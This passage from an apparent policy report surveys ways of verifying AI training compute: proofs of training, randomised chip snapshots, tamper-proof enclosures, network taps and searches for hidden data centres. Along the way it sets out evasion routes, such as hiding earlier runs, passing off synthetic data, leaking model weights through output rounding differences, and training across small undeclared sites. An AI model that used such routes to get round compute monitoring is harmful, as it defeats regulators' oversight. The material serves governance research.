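The measured slowdown rose from 1.6% with 2,048-token training examples to 8.2% with 8,192-token ones, so training on much longer texts could push the total slowdown to 10% or more. The test also did not use a common method of dividing individual matrix operations among chips. For that method, the repeatable settings tried reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. The effect on total training time may be small, but it was not measured.

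They list thirteen open problems:

- For the proofs, researchers need a shortcut for checking floating-point matrix multiplication, a cheaper proof of each multiplication and addition, and a working proof of the backward pass.
- For repeatable training, they need faster code for the attention mechanism and support for different makers' chips.
- For the hardware, they need an open network tap that works at full speed, a way to match network traffic to the model's numbers, a way to observe traffic inside each machine, and a test that separates random chip errors from cheating.
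- The design also has to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres.
- Finally, developers need a tool that converts ordinary training code into the committed specification.

The backward pass is the biggest risk. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic for a transformer (the design behind modern language models) with even a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that failure to produce one would force them to redesign the protocol, so the 36-month forecast depends on a result that may not be possible. Chip errors are a less obvious difficulty, because a dishonest developer could try to pass off its own changes as chip errors. The researchers expect roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's.

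The proof does not support mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, so it cannot cover much of current frontier training. For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would also have to commit to which parameters handled each token. For reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to cover how the model generated its attempts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting there with tasks that have a fixed scoring rule, such as code that either passes its tests or fails. They say they began with ordinary pre-training because it is simpler and every later stage builds on it.

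### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof covers only the steps between the starting weights and the final model. In the earlier example, the developer hid the run that produced its starting weights, and it could still prove every step it declared. A commitment to the starting weights doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the developer from swapping the weights later and doesn't show where they came from.

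If the developer claims to have trained from scratch, the verifier needs to know that the starting weights were random. Choi and colleagues propose calculating them from the data. The developer hashes the whole dataset together with a 32-bit number of its choice, and a public random-number generator turns the result into the starting weights and the order of the training data. The verifier can repeat the calculation to check the weights. The developer can try about 4 billion numbers, but it has no practical way to find one that produces the weights of a trained model.

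Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this check for a later version, which would need precise public rules for generating the weights on different systems. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the complete starting state, but having that state doesn't show how it was produced.

Many developers legitimately start from an existing model, so a rule requiring random initial weights wouldn't work for them. The verifier would also need a proof for the earlier model, and for any model before that. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof with public hashes of the weights before and after fine-tuning, so a verifier could link one proof to the next. The verifier can trace the models back only until it reaches one whose developer kept no transcript.

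The European Commission's total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic training data. A proof of the training run doesn't cover that compute, and a hash of the dataset doesn't reveal where the text came from.

A developer can prove that a committed model produced a particular output, and it could attach such proofs to the synthetic data it declares. If the developer passes synthetic data off as ordinary text, it won't offer a proof, and every training step will still pass verification. To find the undeclared compute used to generate the data, the verifier would need evidence from the chips that generated it.

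## Can chips and networks supply logs that a distrustful verifier would accept?

A developer's servers record what its chips do, but the developer can edit those records. A verifier looking for undeclared work needs records that the developer can't change unnoticed. Researchers have proposed generating such records on the AI chips or on the network cables that connect the chips.

### Snapshots on a random sample of chips

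Shavit's plan for catching undeclared training starts with the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. A large model is spread over many chips, so each chip's memory holds only some of the weights. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies those weights to the developer's storage, computes a hash of the copy, and keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. The timing is random so that the developer can't swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.

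An inspector later reads the hashes, and the developer has to produce a training transcript that accounts for each one. A genuine transcript shows how much compute had gone into the model by then. A developer with a secret run would have to reveal it, forge a transcript or tamper with the chip.

The inspector must examine the chip in person because someone with unlimited access to it can defeat its security features and make it send false reports. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage. The inspector checks the serial number, reads the log and looks for tampering, either at the data centre or at a neutral site.

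The verifier only has to catch one chip from each run. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP lasts 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100-class chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the run needs about 32,500 chips, or 3.25% of a fleet of one million. The chance that n random inspections miss all of them is (1 − 0.0325)^n, which falls to 5% at 91 inspections.

A worldwide scheme would need more inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of them were H100-class, the sample sizes for a 95% chance of detection would be:

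| Size of run | Chips in the run | Inspections among 1 million chips | Inspections among 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 91 | 1,860 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 920 | 18,600 |

The smaller run matters because, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Using half as many chips for twice as long wouldn't help a developer much, because each chip would go through two rounds of inspections.

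Only snapshots taken after a model passes the limit prove a violation, so a run that stops just past the limit would leave very few of them. The verifier could avoid this problem by investigating any run that has passed half the limit. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. In the 10^26 example, about 99% of the chips would then have at least one useful snapshot from the last 45 days, and the required sample would rise only from 91 chips to 92.

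Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, could catch training runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world with 90% probability. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections a year per inspector.

All these figures assume that the verifier knows about every chip and that each log is either intact or visibly damaged. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features that the plan needs. Data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to tell this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

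*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a possible way to narrow this gap. The researchers taught a classifier to recognise training from hardware readings, using more than 1,400 labelled records. Their workloads included 59 disguised training jobs. The method depends on genuine readings, so the log still needs protection.

### Counting operations inside a sealed enclosure

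With snapshots, the verifier still has to work out the compute from a transcript. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could certify the total compute. In this design, known as FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret key that the chip uses to sign its records.

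Guarantee processors on different chips can exchange signed records of what their chips did. Combining these records across a cluster could prove that training a model used less than, say, 10^25 FLOP without revealing the exact figure. The total must count each piece of work only once. Suppose 1,000 chips continue training a model that has already used 10^24 FLOP. If every chip's record included that earlier compute, the records would add up to more than 10^27 FLOP, so the system has to keep the earlier total separate from each chip's new work.

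FlexHEG could also support the claim that a given set of chips had never trained a model above a threshold, but this would not rule out hidden training on other chips.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments, and every party would have to trust the supply chain that produced it.

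### Moving the evidence off the chip

Harack and colleagues see serious obstacles to adding new features to AI chips. The work might need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, which guard their designs closely. A rival state would also want to know that the new features had no hidden purpose, but nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Even if the states agreed on a design, the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI chips.

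Devices elsewhere in the data centre avoid much of this. A device that only records network traffic doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so two states could produce it together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices could be designed, built and deployed in as little as several months with focused work.

They expect the whole system to take longer. They think rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today, but that a few years of intense work could make them verifiable at scale. Their summary of what would be possible assumes five years of serious effort.

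They describe two ways to produce the evidence:

- Confidential computing uses features that some leading AI chips already have. The chip hides the data from the machine's operator, attests which code ran and produces cryptographic commitments to both.
- In the network approach, devices on the cables make commitments to all the traffic. Inspectors confirm that no data can travel by another route.

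In both cases, the developer later sends the original data to a neutral data centre that the two sides build and guard together. Software there checks the data against the commitments and tests whether the work followed the rules. Only the result leaves the data centre, so neither side sees the other's secrets.

Confidential computing could start sooner because the chips already exist, but a state would have to trust a foreign company's chip. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs using several GPUs, although the company had suggested that its next generation would. The network approach does not rely on the AI chip, but Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about how difficult and costly it would be at scale, and how long it would take. They suggest that states could use both, so that a cheat would have to defeat two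 independent systems.

### Network taps and what they can miss

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for a network gateway that covers every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier later picks some of them at random, and the developer has to supply the original traffic to a secure facility. The facility re-executes the declared work to see whether it explains that traffic. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

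Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the developer can confirm that the gateway is sending only the correct hashes. The gateway also evens out the timing of network messages and overwrites parts of their headers, because a developer could use either to smuggle out information.

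Cankaya and colleagues have so far tested the idea only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers point to existing equipment that performs the separate tasks at such speeds, and they expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

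The gateway is meant to stop a developer from getting a secretly trained model out of the building. It doesn't measure training compute, and the developer could still train such a model inside. The largest remaining leak is in the text that AI models send to customers. Rounding differences, which also complicate re-running training, force the verifier to tolerate small mismatches, and these could carry hidden information. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable outputs would close this leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software designed to produce them. The verifier would still need physical monitoring to rule out other routes, such as radio signals.

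In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, Cankaya describes a larger system that includes network taps. The audit facility is inside the developer's data centre, so confidential data never has to leave. It contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same sample of traffic and check it independently, and no result leaves the facility unless they agree.

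Re-executing the work requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each party therefore uses a simpler, trusted computer to send the fast chip the inputs and withhold the developer's declared answer, so that a compromised chip can't simply copy it.

Cankaya considers total training FLOP too coarse a measure to catch covert AI development. The proposed system would instead collect enough evidence to identify each pass of data through a model. This is more evidence than is needed to check a compute threshold, but it would make it harder to disguise one job as another.

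Training is harder to monitor with network taps than serving a model to customers is. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so taps around them mainly capture text. In training, chips throughout the cluster exchange huge amounts of data, so the verifier has to either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its much faster internal links. Randomly sampling those links might make tapping them affordable, but engineers are still investigating whether passive taps work at such speeds.

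As an optional check for hidden work, the verifier could fill a group of servers' memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it. Fast, correct answers would show that the memory had no room left for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the disks.

The system is still a proposal, which Cankaya published to invite criticism. Both sides would have to rely on guards, sensors and inspections to keep the taps in place. They would also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch came from cheating or a malfunction.

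### Showing that a data centre isn't training at all

For data centres that only serve customers, a verifier could try to rule out frontier training without examining each job. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces protocols that test whether a data centre's work is "compartmentalised". The researchers argue that inference (running a finished model) naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it.

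Training differs from answering customers in how much earlier work each result depends on. A model's answer to one customer depends on fixed weights and that customer's text, perhaps a million tokens at most. The final weights from a training run on a trillion tokens depend on all trillion, because every update builds on the previous one. A verifier could therefore look for results that depend on far more data or computation than an ordinary answer does.

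The researchers argue that a data centre couldn't pass their protocols while doing frontier training, even with a training method designed to evade them. The argument is theoretical, so its strength depends on whether it covers every possible training method. If it holds, developers could keep their models and customers' data private.

Even then, a data centre could pass while generating synthetic data whose compute should count toward a model's training total, because generating data is also inference. The verifier would still have to find out where the data went.

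Researchers also disagree about how soon any check of this kind could work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* states that its author knew of no prototype strong enough to give confidence that verifying inference would substantially slow training.

### Chips that nobody declared

A tap can't record traffic in a building the verifier doesn't know about, and a random sample can't include an unregistered chip. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared compute out of their design. Harack and colleagues expect states to look for undeclared sites with satellites and intelligence operations.

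Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well such searches might work. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It had focused on large facilities, so a fuller search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that other records could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

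They conclude that existing methods can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't hiding them. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. They can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 100,000 would reach California's threshold of 10^26 in the same time.

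The 10,000 figure is based on one public analysis of satellite images, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

A developer might be able to train a frontier model across many small sites instead of one large one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled such training over ordinary internet connections and concluded that it could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, using sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. The hardware would cost tens of millions of dollars at the EU threshold and billions at California's, because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

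These figures are extrapolations. The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman considers the conclusion robust but the exact figures uncertain, especially above 10^26 FLOP.

Rahman recommends tracking individual chips, protecting whistleblowers, inspecting suspected sites and requiring registration based on memory as well as speed. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not be enough. Some chips could report their approximate location by answering coded messages from known servers, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Shavit's random inspections would still work if the chips were registered, because the odds of detection depend on the number of chips in the run, not their location.

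If the developer declares all its sites, a verifier could also monitor the links between them. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant suggested treating each cluster as an island whose traffic the developer has to explain. The verifier would sample the fibre links at random, so the developer couldn't predict which link it would check or when.

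Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. This doesn't contradict the optimism of Harack and colleagues, whose timetable concerns computing in data centres under the agreement. On either view, verification would need the search for other sites to succeed.

Koopmanschap and Barten may be too confident about monitoring at known sites. They treat it as sufficient partly because inspectors could cut the power if all else failed. Cutting the power might enforce a ban on training, but a regulator applying a compute threshold wants lawful work to continue. The regulator would need the taps, logs and audit facilities, which still exist mostly as designs.

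New chips are easier to account for, because only a few companies can make the essential parts. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, a developer could hide only chips made before the agreement, and that stock would age without growing.
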